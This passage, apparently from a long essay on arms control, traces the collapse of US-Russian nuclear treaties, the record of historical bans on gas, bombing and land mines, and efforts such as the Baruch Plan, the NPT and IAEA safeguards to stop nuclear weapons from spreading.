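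New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It also didn't cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Perkovich puts the US stockpile at about 31,000 warheads at its peak and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000, with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia now. The treaties don't account for all of this reduction, since the end of the Cold War removed the purpose of many weapons, but they let each government see that the other was cutting too.

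### Three exits and an expiry

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, although Russia was complying with it. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American officials wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from a state like North Korea. The treaty prohibited nationwide defences. The United States has since deployed 44 interceptors for such a defence in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed it at a single site.

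Russian planners worried more about what might come later. The day after the American exit, Russia withdrew from START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone as answers to American defences. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia condemned "Golden Dome", President Trump's plan for a much larger shield with interceptors in orbit, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*.

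The INF Treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. American officials later explained that Russia had fired the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired it over shorter distances from a truck. Together, they said, these tests let Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia said that the missile could fly no farther than 480 km and displayed its launch canister in January 2019. American officials did not attend, because seeing the canister would not show them how far the missile could fly.

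Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the argument. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The American accusation looks stronger now, because Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

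New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty did not provide for suspension. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now expected to inspect the same bases. Whatever his other motives, his objection was a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off. Data exchanges ended too, but Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits.

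Dumbacher points out in *Nukes Without Limits* that New START allowed only one extension. The two presidents had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

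### Cheating, technology, China and Ukraine

Cheating can't explain all these endings. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating it, and withdrew later, when Russia was complying. Bad relations aren't a sufficient explanation either, since Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the INF Treaty while the United States was arming guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

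The ABM Treaty ended mainly because missile technology had spread to smaller states and American officials believed that defences had improved. The United States had a legal reason to leave the INF Treaty because Russia had cheated, and a military reason because China, which was not a party, could build missiles that the treaty banned. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. Russia had complained for years that its neighbours could build missiles that it could not. Perkovich suggests that this kind of shift in the balance may have tempted Russia to cheat, and that parties that want to keep a treaty should adjust its terms before one of them feels cornered. This is good advice, but following it would have required China to accept limits on its most useful weapons.

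New START's inspections broke down mainly because relations between the United States and Russia collapsed over Ukraine. China was a bigger factor in the American decision to let the limits lapse. But the loss of inspections mattered to that decision too, because Putin offered to keep the numerical limits without resuming inspections. The United States could no longer have properly checked the most important part of those limits, the number of warheads on each missile.

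A third large arsenal makes parity hard to define. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550 and China 600, the United States wants 2,150. Russia then wants 2,150 too, which raises the American requirement to 2,750, and so on. No numbers satisfy both countries unless China has none. Russia complicates this further by asking for limits on Britain and France, and the French president has announced that he will enlarge France's arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

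A country that needs only enough surviving warheads to retaliate against each rival does not have to match the two combined. Perkovich observes that advocates of a larger American force have offered no plausible way to stop Russia and China from countering it. Many American officials reply that the United States must also protect allies in Europe and Asia, possibly in two wars at once, and that being able to retaliate is not enough for that.

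### Three accounts of the collapse

Russian officials blame the United States. In July 2026, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said New START had lapsed because Washington wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). He probably meant stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. His account leaves out Russia's refusal to admit inspectors.

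Trump has called New START "badly negotiated" and said Russia was grossly violating it, as The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026) reports. He wants a new treaty that includes China. The evidence for his charge of violation is stronger on inspections than on the number of weapons, since Russia said it was staying within the limits even after it suspended its participation in the treaty.

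China says that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that they should make deep cuts first. Independent estimates for 2025 gave China about 600 warheads, but the number was rising quickly. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined further meetings because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's position makes sense if it does not want to be locked into third place, much as the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a freeze when it was far behind.

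### After New START

Russia's foreign ministry said in early February 2026 that Russia was no longer bound by New START's limits. A week later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to believe the Americans were "in no hurry to abandon these limits", according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The United States has made no matching promise. Vedomosti reported that in July a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the United States had chosen an arms race. The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours such treaties, calls a build-up possible but not inevitable in *The End of New START and What's Next?*.

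Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections it has to estimate how many warheads the other has loaded. *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026) calls this a fragile foundation, and it will become more fragile if either side starts to plan for the worst case.

The old difficulty with small underground tests has also returned. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russian tests, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. Trump's energy secretary then said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly setting off a small nuclear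 explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the international monitoring network said that day's signals were too weak for it to identify their cause. American officials have also accused Russia of very small tests, while Russia says it still observes the moratorium the Soviet Union began in 1990. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests and allow on-site inspections, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

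On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. It repeats the line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it sets no limits on weapons and no date for the talks.

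Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed it in January 2022, and Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine the following month. Endorsing the sentence is therefore a poor guide to what a state will do next.

The leaders' statements outside the declaration were a little more informative. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. On the same morning, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000, which he called "a hard thing." If he described the offer accurately, the two governments have at least begun to discuss terms. Chinese and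 American officials have also met quietly this year about the testing allegations.

The next day, Ryabkov said that the meeting might become a starting point but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to RIA Novosti. In early December, Lavrov told a forum in Doha that reviving the earlier arms control agreements would hardly be useful, Kommersant reported.

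## Why have some weapons bans held while others were broken?

The nuclear treaties set limits in peacetime, when each side could count the other's missiles and complain about what it found. A ban on using a weapon has to hold during a war, when armies want every advantage. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany never used gas in battle against each other, but they were bombing each other's cities within the first year. In their CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked for the reasons behind such differences to judge which limits on military AI might work.

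### Do states want the ban, and can they keep it?

Scharre and Lamberth call a ban desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. By horror they mean needless suffering, harm to civilians, or a threat to the political order. Military value usually counts for more than horror. Nuclear weapons are far worse than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon gives so decisive an advantage.

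A ban is feasible if states can agree on a clear line, their forces can stay within it, each state can see what the others are doing, and few states need to take part. Even then, restraint in wartime depends mostly on fear of reprisal, which Scharre and Lamberth call reciprocity. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

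The argument can be written as an inequality. A government breaks a ban when

v > rh + c

An army holds back from using a banned weapon when v < rh + c, where v is what the army would gain from using it, r is the chance that the enemy replies in kind, h is the harm that reply would do, and c is any other penalty, such as sanctions. Suppose using gas against troops with masks has a value of 2, the enemy is 90 percent likely to reply with gas, and the reply would do harm of 5. The army holds back because the expected harm from the reply, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, is greater than the gain. Against an enemy with no masks and no gas, v might be 4 and r is zero, so only c could deter the army.

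Scharre compiled a table of 44 attempts at arms control for his doctoral thesis, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. It lists each rule's type, legal status and motive, with a short verdict on whether the rule worked. From this evidence, Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status made little difference and that complete bans did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances.

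| Rule | What it still allowed in war | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of towns (1907) | Attacks on places with defences | Failed |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | Sinking a ship after a warning, once its crew was safe | Failed |
| Land mines (1980) | Marked minefields, and mines near military targets | Failed |
| Incendiary weapons (1980) | Some attacks on military targets | Mixed |
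| Gas and germ weapons (1925) | Nothing | Largely held in the Second World War |
| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980) | Nothing | Held |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | Held |

The rule that submarines must warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it shows how restricting a weapon's use without banning it can fail. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the ship's crew. German captains obeyed similar rules at the start of the First World War, but within months Germany declared that it would sink ships around Britain without warning.

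The simplicity of a ban may matter less than it seems, though. Submarines and bombers were extremely useful, while no army depended on blinding lasers or on bullets that leave glass in the body. States may accept a complete ban on weapons they can do without and insist on exceptions for those they want. CNAS suggests that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have held. But when Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, the other delegates voted it down, when many of them thought submarines were good only for defending coasts.

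### Gas cylinders and undefended towns

At The Hague in 1899, European powers promised not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. It was a poor defence, because Germany had already fired chemical shells twice, with no effect, and the Hague rules also banned poison in general. (The CNAS table counts the ban on poison as a success and the ban on gas shells as a failure, so its verdicts depend partly on how it divides up the cases.)

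Better wording might not have stopped Germany, since both sides were soon firing gas shells, which plainly broke the promise. In early 1915 armies were desperate to break the deadlock in the trenches, Germany feared that France would use gas first, and nobody knew how little gas would achieve. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

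A second Hague conference in 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns by any means, including from the air. Its delegates did not foresee that anti-aircraft guns would make a city count as defended without doing much to protect it. In September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Germany agreed. It then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do almost nothing to retaliate.

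Hitler was more careful with Britain, which had bombers. He told his air force to attack military targets and reserved for himself any decision on terror raids. But restraint had been weakening since May, when Britain began attacking German factories and railways with bombers so inaccurate that they hit whole towns. Then, on 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. German commanders also hoped that raids on London would draw out the remaining British fighters.

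Invented figures show how much accidents matter when each side punishes every breach. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that one side hits a city by mistake and the other retaliates, restraint has a 54 percent chance of surviving a year and a 3 percent chance of surviving the 68 months of the war in Europe. Gas stayed in depots under central control, so a mistake was less likely. If the monthly chance of a mistaken gas attack and retaliation is 0.2 percent, restraint has an 87 percent chance of lasting the whole war.

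### Why armies held back gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war but let states keep them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound by it if an enemy used gas first. By 1939 all the major powers had stocks, and during the Second World War Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

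Whether a state had ratified the Geneva Protocol does not explain whether it used gas. Italy had ratified it and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Neither Japan nor the United States had ratified it, but only Japan used gas, in China.

Fear of retaliation fits the cases better, because Ethiopia and China, which were both attacked with gas, had none to use in return. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps but did not use it against armies that could retaliate in kind. It had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers thought the Allies probably had them too.

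CNAS gives more weight to a third explanation: governments had learned from the previous war that gas would not change the result. It says Britain planned to use gas on any ports the Germans captured rather than on the invasion beaches, where explosives would work better. But General Alan Brooke, who commanded Britain's home forces in 1940, later wrote that he had intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches. Gas also forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim.

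The two explanations are hard to separate because gas works best against people without masks, who usually have no gas to retaliate with. In July 1944, Churchill asked his advisers to consider gas attacks on German cities. They gave both reasons against it, saying that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate, and he reluctantly dropped the idea.

Fear of retaliation alone makes it harder to explain why the United States didn't use gas against Japan. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against a gas attack, and American planners considered using gas in the invasion. But Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first, and the United States kept that promise until the war ended. The protocol probably helped by giving both sides an obvious limit. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some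 gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom.

### Reciprocity in 48 wars

The political scientist James Morrow tested reciprocity on a much larger set of cases. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) says he covered 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. His book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), describes splitting each war into pairs of enemies and scoring how each side treated the other on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians, bombing and gas. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners therefore count as separate cases. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent none.

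Enemies tended to behave alike. Their scores matched exactly in 54 percent of the cases Morrow could compare, and were within one step of each other in 93 percent. But unrelated scores with the same overall frequencies would match in about a third of cases and fall within one step in about three-quarters. Some of the similarity may also arise because some issues go badly for both sides in most wars. Morrow still finds reciprocity in a fuller statistical analysis that accounts for the issue, the intensity of the war and other factors.

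Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* found that a treaty by itself made little difference to compliance. But when both sides had ratified one, each responded between 28 and 162 percent more strongly to the other's breaches, and full compliance was somewhat more common. This qualifies the CNAS finding that legal status hardly matters, because ratification seems to work through the threat of a response. Morrow also found that democracies complied more when they had ratified, while ratification made no difference for other governments.

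Compliance was best for chemical and germ weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to how much soldiers can do without orders. Any soldier can shoot a civilian, but he can't use gas unless his commanders issue it. When undisciplined soldiers commit crimes, the enemy may mistake these for official policy and retaliate, much as Britain did after the stray bombs on London.

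The record on gas probably overstates compliance. When specialist histories reported no use, Morrow scored a state as fully compliant even if it had no gas, reasoning that it could have made some. His scores also cover whole wars, so they can't show who broke a rule first. Lamberth and Scharre write that violations on one side "almost always" led to violations on the other. Morrow is more cautious in his draft, writing that responses generally did not match the violations that provoked them and that the process was not tit for tat.

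### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

Armies can detect a gas attack more easily than they can detect weapons kept in an enemy's laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making and storing germ weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin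 admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, after defectors described the programme. Some Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to prove that it wasn't.

CNAS calls the Biological Weapons Convention one of the most successful bans ever. No government is known to have used germ weapons in a major war since, but the treaty failed to bind the Soviet Union, one of the two states that mattered most. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that inspections would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The transparency–security trade-off is severe for germ weapons because they can be made in a small space with much the same equipment as vaccines.

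The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared, eleven years after the final deadline.

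Destroying stocks of chemical weapons also removes the threat of retaliation in kind, a threat that helped restrain armies in the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention has to replace it with inspections and other penalties, which can be uncertain, as Syria showed. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had not declared everything, and it used sarin again in 2017. It also dropped chlorine on towns. Inspectors could not have prevented this by destroying stocks, because waterworks all over the world use chlorine. The victims had no gas to retaliate with, and American missile strikes on Syrian bases in 2017 and 2018 did not end the attacks for good.

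More recent accusations involve a stronger state. In 2024 the United States said Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but bars armies from using it as a weapon. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front but has not said who was responsible.

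### The mine ban and Russia's neighbours

After the 1980 rules on land mines failed, campaigners pressed for a complete ban. Members of the original treaty had to agree by consensus, and only 14 states supported a ban at their talks in 1995. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. It bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, but permits mines meant for vehicles. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals since its signing. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

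Five members close to Russia then left the Ottawa Convention. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* reports that Lithuania's exit took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026. Estonia and Latvia had left by the end of 2025, and Poland followed on 20 February. In The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, Poland's deputy defence minister said that Russia has "very aggressive intentions" and promised to lay mines only if an attack looked realistic.

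Anti-personnel mines had come to seem more valuable. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes a Polish member of parliament as saying that Ukraine had slowed Russia's invasion with almost three million of them. That figure is doubtful, because in June 2022 Human Rights Watch had found no credible evidence that Ukraine had used any, although it later reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered some around the city of Izium. Russia had certainly used them in Ukraine.

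The treaty also gave these countries no protection from Russian mines. In the inequality, r is zero because Russia would lay mines whatever Poland did. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces how older laws of war applied only between states that had accepted the same rules, and let one side suspend them if the other broke them. Later humanitarian law requires each side to comply even if the other doesn't, as the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* explains. Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, so a member that wants to respond to Russian mines with its own has to leave.

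Withdrawing from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, normally takes six months, but a country at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from quitting when mines were most tempting, but the rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to quit before it starts. Ukraine, which is already at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say it cannot do that, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

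Leaders have given up weapons in quiet times and taken them back when a threat appeared. Henry VIII restricted guns to wealthy Englishmen in 1523 and lifted the restriction in 1543, when England went to war with France. From the early 1600s, Japan had no dangerous neighbour and few rebellions, and its rulers let firearms almost disappear. They took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853.

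A country with a threatening neighbour does not always leave the mine ban, though. Norway also borders Russia, and in 2025 it said it would stay. About 160 countries are still members. Many of them may give up little by keeping the ban, but the five that left had kept it for more than a decade after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Poland finished destroying its mines in 2016.

Countries that left the landmine treaty can't simply go back to where they were before they joined. Poland has to start making mines again, and Finland plans to buy them. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that Finland's purchase would endanger civilians. Under the Geneva Protocol, by contrast, a government that changed its mind about gas could have used it within days.

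## Can a treaty keep a dangerous technology from spreading?

Finland can buy new land mines to replace its old ones, but a country that has never built a nuclear weapon would need years to make one. Most of that time would be spent making the fuel, and other governments would have a chance to notice. Governments have therefore tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading as well as to limit existing arsenals. They first tried to stop the spread in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

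### The Baruch Plan

A group of American officials and experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced the first detailed scheme in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because much the same plants can make fuel for power stations and for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant. Only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, so finding one run by anyone else would prove a breach. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

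Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to a UN commission on 14 June. It kept international control of dangerous activities and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive, 1946). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

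The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. The United States would have had to give up its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium. He said Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to go on playing.

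The veto took up much of the debate but probably mattered less than that suggests. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side had shown any inclination to change its position in six months of talks.

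### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe study the years 1943 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. In repeated-game terms, these officials gave too little weight to future rounds because they thought an arms race was a long way off.

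The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more weight on the bomb itself, which they argue drove the two countries towards confrontation. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that pursuing it would ruin him politically.

Soviet documents show slightly more willingness to compromise than the public debate did. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, after a Soviet scientist warned that his country seemed to oppose any verification. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

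Stalin had reason to fear inspectors even if he had been willing to give up the bomb. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Zaidi and Dafoe list poor intelligence about targets among the reasons the United States never attacked. Baruch's proposed survey of Soviet uranium and industrial plants would have supplied much of that intelligence.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances might have, such as equal military forces or Stalin's death in 1945. The evidence on Stalin supports them. But the United States never offered to stop making bombs at an early stage, so we don't know how the Soviet Union would have responded.

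### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament "in good faith". The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

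The most valuable part of the bargain may be that a country's neighbours make the same promise, which this usual account leaves out. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes during the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and they joined the NPT only later, in 1995 and 1998. The many countries with no prospect of building a bomb gave up very little by joining.

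Civilian technology is a risky incentive to offer countries for forgoing weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

### How inspectors check the material

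The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects non-nuclear members' facilities under agreements known as safeguards. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, much as a bank does of its money, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and measure. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. The basic calculation is

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

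The IAEA's unit of measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The agency also sets a target for how soon it should detect a diversion, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
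| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These targets are hard to meet at plants that handle material in bulk. If a factory processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can't rely on the accounts alone. The significant quantity of 8 kg may also be set too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

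Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. They regularly visited the declared fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings there. The world learned of the programme only after the Gulf War. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and take swabs that may reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary.

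The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers hold vetoes (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* says an agreement's viability depends partly on the ability to detect violations in time and on the response to them.

### South Africa gave up the bomb and North Korea built one

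In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 would have them by 1975. Nine have them now. His forecast was a warning rather than a careful estimate, and some of the countries people worried about, such as Sweden, gave up their plans before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before joining the NPT in 1991. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to give up power. The treaty did not cause the decision to disarm, but it helped South Africa prove that it had done so. Inspectors checked the remaining uranium against years of production records and found that the two were consistent.

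North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. It said it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

The United States then offered a side payment. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. It broke down in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. (The power reactors were never finished.)

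CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a strong record, but North Korea made its first plutonium while it was a member. The IAEA detected its false declaration within months, but other governments could not agree on a response that would have stopped North Korea, partly because China opposed sanctions and North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

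### Iran and its missing uranium

Iran, also a member, hid an enrichment programme until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Years of sanctions and talks led to a deal in 2015 with the five recognised nuclear powers and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, keep no more than about 203 kg of it, and accept much closer monitoring. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

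Both limits mattered because most of the work of enrichment comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, seven of them uranium-235, and removes only the others, it must remove about 809 atoms to reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, another 179 to reach 60 percent, and only four more to reach 90 percent, the level usually used in bombs. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make fuel for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, which gave inspectors and governments more time to react.

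The United States left the deal in 2018. President Trump complained that it did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By November 2021 it had 2,489.7 kg of enriched uranium, according to Radio Farda, about twelve times the limit. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

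On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain undeclared material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency, which had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, withdrew its inspectors. According to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran agreed in September to terms for their return but cancelled the agreement in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but there is no peace deal.

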